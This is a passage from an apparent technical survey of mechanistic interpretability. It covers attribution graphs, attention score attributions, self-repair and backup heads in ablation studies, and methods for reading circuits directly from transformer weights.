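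$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training makes $\hat y^\ell$ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features.

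In an 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLP layers with the substitute preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make the substitute match the original. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and hold these fixed. At each layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's. If the real layer writes 5 along some direction and the transcoder writes 3.8, the error term supplies 1.2. The combined model then gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, but it would do so even with a bad transcoder, because the error terms make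 up any difference.

The only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's threshold, so everything a feature receives is a sum of separate contributions. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. For example, suppose a feature receives input from one feature with activation 2 and weight 0.8, from another with activation 0.5 and weight −0.4, and from an error node that contributes 0.3. Its total input is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7.

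Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune those with little direct or indirect influence on the output, which typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. People then label the features and group those that play similar roles on the prompt. None of the automatic grouping methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could replace this manual work.

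One graph traces how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying the word's first letter, which activate features for saying "DAG". "National" appears to have little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph can't show.

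### Checking the graph

The graph describes a substitute for the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions by changing features in the original. They usually multiply the activations of a group of features by −1, then check whether downstream features and the output change as predicted. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for each word also suppressed the features for its initial.

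They ran a similar test on the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. This is good evidence for separate pathways. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 and 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

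These tests keep attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they can't reveal effects that depend on changes in attention. In the acronym tests, the researchers also chose the layer range with the largest effect on the output for each intervention, which makes the effects look stronger than a typical choice would. The researchers describe the results as generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

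In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to many behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So a researcher shouldn't expect an arbitrary prompt to work as well as their published examples, which include rhyming and medical diagnosis. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source library that others can use to make their own graphs.

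### Explaining where the model attends

Many of the unhelpful graphs fail because they hold attention patterns fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but it doesn't explain the interesting step of finding the name to copy.

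Kamath and colleagues answer this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They call these contributions QK attributions. Suppose sparse autoencoders write the residual stream at the query position as $\sum_i f_iu_i$ and at the key position as $\sum_j g_jv_j$, leaving aside constants and errors. The score is then

$$s = \sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(u_i^T W_{QK}\,v_j\big).$$

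If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Constants and reconstruction errors contribute further terms, and all the terms sum exactly to the score.

A researcher also needs to know which attention heads matter for a given edge. This is hard with transcoders, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead placed autoencoder features at every layer of the residual stream, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. This let them calculate each head's contribution separately. But the edges also pass through the real MLP layers, so they are no longer linear and may describe the prompt less reliably.

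In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy the name respond to two kinds of feature pair, one that makes them attend to names in general and one that makes them attend to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads move the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name from "Aunt" to "Sally". The attention scores of these earlier heads come mainly from features for a first name at "Sally" and features for a title at "Aunt". In the small attention-only models of 2021, by contrast, the corresponding head attended to the previous token whatever it was. Kamath and colleagues had not yet studied the effect of position, so Haiku's heads may also use position.

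To test the account, they weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used it to compute attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required changing about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, partly because other heads seemed to compensate.

A second case connects more directly to the weights. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses some heads that attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others that do so when it doesn't. The $W_{QK}$ matrices have mostly positive eigenvalues in the first group and mostly negative ones in the second, as expected if the heads detect matches and mismatches. This check doesn't depend on the labels of any features. The same heads also seemed to distinguish right from wrong answers to a sum.

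QK attributions explain individual attention scores, but not the competition between positions that softmax creates. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but have no automatic way to pick out the comparisons that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand, as in the multiple-choice example.

Jermyn and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that accounts for this competition during training. It learns matched pairs of query and key features, adds up their scores, applies softmax and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern. They presented it as a promising direction but not yet a solution.

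### Weights on a single prompt

An attribution graph contains real information about weights. Take a source feature at position $j$ that writes along the direction $d_s$, and a target feature at a later position $i$ that reads along $e_t$. With one attention layer between them, and leaving aside normalisation, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,\big(e_t^T W^h_{OV}\,d_s\big).$$

The part in brackets is a product of fixed weights, so it is the same on every prompt. Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to connect tokens, but here it connects features. The activation $a_s$ and the attention proportions $A^h_{ij}$ come from running the model on the prompt. If only one head is relevant, its bracketed product is 0.5, and its attention proportion is 1, then the edge is 2 when the source has activation 4, but 0.1 when it has activation 0.2. Pruning would probably keep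 the first edge and remove the second.

The graph therefore describes the model's behavior only on its prompt, even though every edge includes weights. It also shows only features active on that prompt. If strong inhibition keeps a feature silent, the graph omits both the feature and the inhibition, although both could matter for a slightly different prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but can be inaccurate further away.

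Some of these weights, the directions $d_s$ and $e_t$, belong to a transcoder rather than to the model. The transcoder learned to imitate the MLP layers from their activations, so a graph can describe a calculation that gives accurate results but that the original neurons perform differently. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid using a transcoder by drawing attribution graphs between pieces of the model's own weight matrices, including those in its attention layers. They use two measures of how strongly a query piece interacts with a key piece, one based on the weights alone and one that uses data.

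## Self-repair and what it does to ablation evidence

Patching, ablation and their gradient approximations all measure a component's importance by what happens when its output changes. This can be misleading when other components compensate, as they do for the three name movers in GPT-2 small. These heads copy the right name to the output, but when Gong and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, made up for much of the loss, and their combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

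Wang and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2022, when removing the name movers lowered the logit difference on their sentences by only 5 per cent. With the name movers removed, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and called the top eight heads "backups". In the intact model, four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can cope with the loss.

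### Direct and total effects

If the final normalisation factor stays fixed, a token's logit is a sum of what each component adds to it. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is how far the logit moves when a researcher ablates the component and lets all the later ones recompute. The two would be equal if nothing later depended on the component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

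$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Suppose head A adds 2 to a logit, and head B adds nothing while A is working but 1.6 when A is gone. (These numbers are invented.)

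| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Although the logit depends entirely on heads A and B, ablating them one at a time gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0. This is because B compensates when A is ablated, and A is still intact when B is ablated.

A component can also have a large direct effect and a small total effect without any backup. Suppose A adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 70% of whatever A wrote. The logit is 0.3, and ablating A lowers it to 0. By the formula, this is 0.7 of self-repair. But no other component has replaced A's contribution; the later component has nothing left to subtract. Researchers call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

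### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token the model had originally ranked first.

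"The Hydra Effect" compares the total effect of ablating a layer with the layer's direct effect on the output. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers that normally lowered the top token's logit lowered it less after the ablation. The effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

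In the middle layers, the two kinds of change together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit between a layer's direct effect and the size of the later compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP layers erasing less (anti-erasure), so the image of new heads growing doesn't fit it well. Increased contributions from attention layers played a larger part after ablations of earlier layers.

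DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues instead conjectured that if training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates such failures would have an advantage during training.

### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one case of anti-erasure in detail by studying head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that lower the correct name's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. If the earlier parts don't predict a repeated word, the head has little to suppress.

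Much of the evidence came from the weights. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the OV weights place the token among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. To study the QK weights, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, which imitates a model about to predict that token. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. They then ran the model on ordinary web text and deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions, so the copy-suppression account holds far beyond the name-completion task.

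If the negative heads work by copy suppression, they should suppress the correct name less when the name movers are removed, because the name movers no longer promote it. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and attributed 39 per cent of the resulting self-repair to the two negative heads. The negative heads also compensate for each other. When the first suppresses a word, it leaves less for the second to suppress, so removing the first makes the second do more.

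The researchers multiplied the name movers' OV weights by the later heads' QK weights and found that when a name mover copies a name, the backup name movers attend to that name less, while the negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backups copy more of the name. But most backups behaved much as before when the researchers removed the name's unembedding direction from what the name movers send to these later heads, so the signal they respond to isn't simply the predicted name. The researchers did not explain what that signal is.

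### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Evidence from whole layers and a single task doesn't establish how common self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on a broad sample of text, focusing on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, there could be almost no compensation on one token and so much on another that it exceeded the head's original effect, and removing the head improved the prediction.

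Part of the compensation came from LayerNorm, which has no trained response to the loss of a head. Let $\sigma$ be the final normalisation factor before the ablation and $\sigma'$ the factor after it. If no later head or MLP layer changes its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. Normalisation then divides by a smaller $\sigma'$, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in the normalisation hides more than half of the head's effect.

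Rushing and Nanda gave a rough estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The results also depend on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens when they ablated with activations from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros. Zero-ablating another head in the same model could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been raising it.

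Anti-erasure also appeared in individual MLP neurons. After Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often restored a tenth or more of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and their effects partly cancelled out, so a short list of repairing neurons omits much of the layer's response.

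Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but they became more cautious after the LayerNorm result, because that effect follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. They also suggest a more general explanation, in which each layer improves the current prediction of the next token, so a head does a task only if earlier components haven't already done it. In support of this, the backup name movers began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive as input. However, induction heads and previous-token heads didn't appear to have backups, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

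The "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests the opposite for induction. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to stop the model from predicting "Sally". They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. The observation comes from one prompt, and they left a closer study for later. Freezing also blocks every other change in those heads' attention, so the reduction doesn't directly measure how many heads act as backups.

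### Searching again after the removal

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they looked for important heads a second time. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general method, conditional co-ablation, which asks how much more a component matters once a chosen set $S$ is gone. Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after ablating the set $M$, and $z_0$ the logits of the intact model. The effect of ablating component $u$ in each condition is

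$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}},$$

and the score is the growth in its size:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the mean of $v$ weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift shared by all the logits, since such a shift doesn't affect the predictions. In the invented example above, ablating B changes the logit by 0 while A is present and by 1.6 once A is gone, so B gets a high score. A head whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions gets a score of zero.

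Gong and colleagues prove that some tests on the intact model cannot find a backup like B. Their construction has a main pathway with strength $q$, which is 1 when the pathway is present and 0 when it is removed. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. With $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ does nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect must therefore treat the two alike. With $q = 0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ destroys the answer while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

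The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover weight reading. The formula shows that $b$ can matter and $n$ can't, so someone who could read the equivalent weights in a real model could tell $b$ from $n$ without ablation. A test that changed the main pathway and the backup together could also tell them apart.

In GPT-2 small, the method had to pick out the eight documented backups from 141 heads. It scored 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of AtP\*, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, scored 0.758. Comparing the two conditions seems to matter more than the particular formula, since AtP\* scored 0.938 when Gong and colleagues applied it before and after the removal and took the difference. Methods that measure effects after the removal also had an advantage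 in this test, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the documented backups by their influence after the name movers were gone.

Two further checks don't have that problem. Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, and recovery of the backups fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. They also removed the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs. This removed a further 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. Holding the normalisation fixed raised recovery to 0.983, so LayerNorm probably didn't produce the result.

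Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. The scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed an induction circuit better than random heads did, but in three of those models they did no better than the next strongest induction heads.

Conditional co-ablation should also miss repair by anti-erasure, because it looks for effects that grow. A negative name mover has a large effect while the name movers are present and a smaller one after those are ablated, so its score should be negative. Yet the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured.

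### Opposition already present in the intact model

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already counteract the signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only removes what they were counteracting. On this account, no component switches on when another fails, although the word "backup" suggests that one does.

They tested this with their dose scale, which runs from 1 for an intact activation, through 0, to −1 for a full swap with the matched statement. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set the core to different doses and measured how much each later direction $r$ then contributed to the right verdict. Their proposed law is

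$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, the fitted values are −0.33 and −0.73. In the intact model it contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, so it opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.33, and at −1 it contributes +0.40. An ablation study would record a rise of 0.73 and call it repair, although the neuron follows the same rule throughout.

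Of the 81 directions after the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted responses at two doses that Ahmad and colleagues held back, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. But those doses lay between the ones used for fitting. A curve also predicted them better than a straight line. The response is smooth and close to linear within this range, but beyond a full swap it levels off and the law fails.

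The weights partly predicted the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output vector aligns with the input weights of each later direction, and compared this with random directions in the same layer. Better aligned directions had larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is a promising use of weight reading, but it predicts only the order of the slopes, not their values or signs, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a direction that supports the core. It also ignores effects that pass through attention patterns, and the alignment correlates with a direction's importance in the intact model about as well as with its slope.

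The main experiments cover one task at a single token, using directions chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a circuit they had not chosen themselves, the one for name completion in GPT-2 small. They varied two of the three name movers and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven fitted the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two backup name movers barely responded. Slope size tracked alignment with the heads' query weights (a rank correlation of 0.82 across ten heads), but not with their key or value weights. McDougall and colleagues had also found that the name movers affect these heads through the heads' queries.

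### Where the accounts conflict

A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model is compatible with both accounts. The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof contributes $1-q$. If $q$ can take values between 0 and 1, this is a line in which the backup's own contribution is 1 and the slope is −1. At full dose ($q=1$), the backup contributes nothing because its own contribution and its opposition to the signal cancel. The real backups also fit this pattern, since their combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal.

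The accounts differ over what happens at the doses in between. Compare that line with an invented switch that turns on when the dose falls below 0.4:

| Dose of the main signal | Contribution of a counterweight | Contribution of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation compares only the top and bottom rows, so it can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch. Gong and colleagues found that the backups contributed more as they removed one, two and then three name movers. This looks gradual, but a group of switches with different thresholds would produce the same pattern. Averaging over sentences can also make a switch look gradual. If a head switches on at a different dose in each sentence, its average response can look like a straight line. The points that Ahmad and colleagues fitted are averages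 over hundreds of pairs.

A decisive experiment would lower all three name movers together in small steps and plot each backup's contribution sentence by sentence. It would hold the normalisation factor and the copy-suppression heads fixed, since both respond to the name movers and can affect the backups' measured contributions. Ahmad and colleagues found that the second negative head's response was curved until they also controlled the first. If the backups respond in proportion to even a small reduction, they are counterweights. If they stay flat and then rise sharply, they are switches. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their more general conjecture would be false if a component had almost no response in the intact model but activated under ablation.

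The evidence for opposition in the intact model is already strong for the copy-suppression head, because its weights, its behaviour on ordinary text and its response to the dose all support it. Whether the backup name movers also act in opposition in the intact model is still an open question. Their slopes were small or undetectable when Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers, whereas Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues removed all three.

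### Reading an ablation result

A small ablation effect can mean that a component is unimportant, that another component compensates for its loss, or that a later component was cancelling most of its output. Measuring the component's direct effect on the logits helps to separate these cases, but only for components that write to the logits directly. An early head that acts through later heads may have no direct effect even when the behaviour depends on it. For such heads, ablating several candidates together, or repeating the search after removing the known circuit, is more informative than running more single ablations.

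Rushing and Nanda think self-repair usually does limited damage to circuit discovery. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is seldom complete, so the important ones still stand out. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components, or components in narrow tasks where the compensation is nearly complete, such as name completion, the standard test case.

Freezing parts of the model can show where the compensation comes from. If an ablation's small effect becomes large when the normalisation factor is held fixed, the repair was mostly rescaling. Holding later heads and MLP layers at their original outputs then shows how much they had compensated. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. Ablating a component with other parts frozen estimates what it contributed in the intact model, whereas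 an ordinary ablation measures how well the model does without it.

Whether backup heads belong in a circuit depends on the researcher's goal. They can have a minor role in an account of how GPT-2 small normally completes a name. But anyone who wants to stop the model from completing names has to find them, because removing the three heads that normally do this leaves nearly nine tenths of the logit difference in place.

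## Attempts to make weights readable again

Unlike the effect of an ablation, a weight is the same on every input, so researchers kept returning to weights even after patching became the usual method. In an ordinary language model, though, the weights connect units that nobody can label, with nonlinear functions in between. Some researchers have therefore changed the units, and others have changed the architecture or trained the model to use fewer connections. A more recent approach splits the weight matrices into simpler pieces.

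### Weights between transcoder features

Suppose a patching experiment shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that English surnames might activate the later feature too, and that the Polish-surname feature might fire on other sentences without activating it. Gradients don't resolve these questions, because they also depend on the input.

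They replaced MLP layers with transcoders. Each transcoder learns to reproduce one layer's output while keeping few features active, by minimising

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where $z_i \ge 0$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Feature $i$ reads the residual stream along an encoder vector $e_i$ and writes to it along a decoder vector $d_i$. At a single token position, an earlier feature $s$ directly contributes $z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$ to a later feature $t$. Attribution graphs use the same split between an activation and a fixed weight, but Dunefsky and colleagues were mainly interested in the fixed part, which they could study without choosing a prompt.

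The same calculation can help label features. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_E^Te_t$ lists how strongly each token in the vocabulary directly excites feature $t$. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, most of them Polish, so the weights alone suggest what the feature detects.

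Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, so the two kinds of features are about equally easy to label. But the transcoder's weights were learned from activations on text. A connection between two of its features holds on every input for the transcoder itself, but it describes the original model only where the transcoder approximates that model well.

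Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to label features this way automatically. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens and earlier features whose weights to a given feature are extreme outliers. The candidates for the feature's description are those tokens, plus the tokens that already describe those earlier features. WeightLens runs each candidate through the model separately and keeps only the ones that activate the feature.

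One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the largest weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt "The team completed all", an attribution graph shows the embedding of "all" contributing 8.91 to the feature and a layer-18 feature contributing 8.03. The graph may disagree with the token weights because it includes routes through attention heads, while the token weights are only the direct product of embedding and encoder. The layer-18 feature has sensible token weights ("All", "all", "ALL") and an unusually strong weight to the layer-20 feature. The weights therefore contained the right explanation, but also a wrong one that looked just as strong.

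Running single tokens can also reject a real connection. A layer-3 feature fires on Python code that draws plots, and it has a strong weight from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Those words don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own, so the method discarded them and kept "receptor", which does activate it but is only part of what it responds to.

With the check in place, WeightLens described 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones that a language model wrote after seeing text that activates each feature. The weight-based descriptions were generally clearer, but they more often missed some of what activates a feature. Features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama were especially hard to describe, since many respond to a word only in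 certain contexts. For such features, the group uses a companion method that traces activations on a dataset.

### MLP layers that multiply

Transcoders leave the original MLP layer unexplained. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, instead trained models with an MLP layer that is easier to analyse. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. It computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry:

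$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

The layer is still nonlinear, but each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any chosen output direction, the weights give a symmetric matrix $Q$ that holds the strength of every pair. Splitting $Q$ into its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives

$$x^TQx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

This is exact for every input. The eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the patterns that most influence the output, and they do not interact with one another.

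A neuron that multiplies two inputs shows how to read the result. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the sum becomes

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The neuron therefore detects when both inputs are 1, and a pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs and similar sizes is the sign of this.

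Pearce and colleagues found such a pair in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature fires after words such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". Its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. Input features for negation interact strongly with features that promote negative words, and the layer reverses the sentiment only when both are present. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues picked this example for its clarity, but many other features were also simple. In three language models, the largest of which had 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active.

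The method needs less data in image classifiers with a single bilinear layer, because each output direction already corresponds to a known class. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors look like strokes of each digit, and networks trained from different starting points had similar ones. Without regularisation, some eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design patterns without running the network or training the patterns, and the patterns made the network misread digits. This is a good test of weight reading because it predicted a failure on images unlike the training data.

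In deeper language models, the output directions have no such ready-made names, so they were taken from sparse autoencoders, which again depend on a dataset. Eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, while features in superposition usually aren't, so a single eigenvector can mix several meanings. Bilinear models reached the same loss as ordinary ones in the same training time, and a slightly worse loss on the same amount of data. But the model must be built with bilinear layers from the start, and the exact formula covers only one MLP layer at a time, without the attention and normalisation around it.

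### Training most weights to be zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Sparsity also gives the residual stream natural coordinates, which an ordinary transformer lacks, because almost any rotation of the stream would fill a sparse model's matrices with nonzero weights. A neuron that takes input from only a few coordinates works best if each one carries useful information, and many coordinates did correspond to recognisable concepts.

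The group wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was held at that unit's average activation. The units were individual neurons and channels (single coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head's vectors), which are much smaller than the attention heads in the name-completion circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

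The simplest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key to attend to the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as its value to copy the type of mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Because there are so few to check, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

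Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An early head attends almost equally to every token, so it writes the average of an open-bracket detector over the text. A later head responds if this average is high enough. Suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

| List | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit closes |
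|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Nested | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Long nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1, which is wrong |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that a long enough list would cause the model to make an error, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. Putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error in the sparse model. These results are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because the researchers derived the predictions from the mechanism and then tested them on inputs outside the original task.

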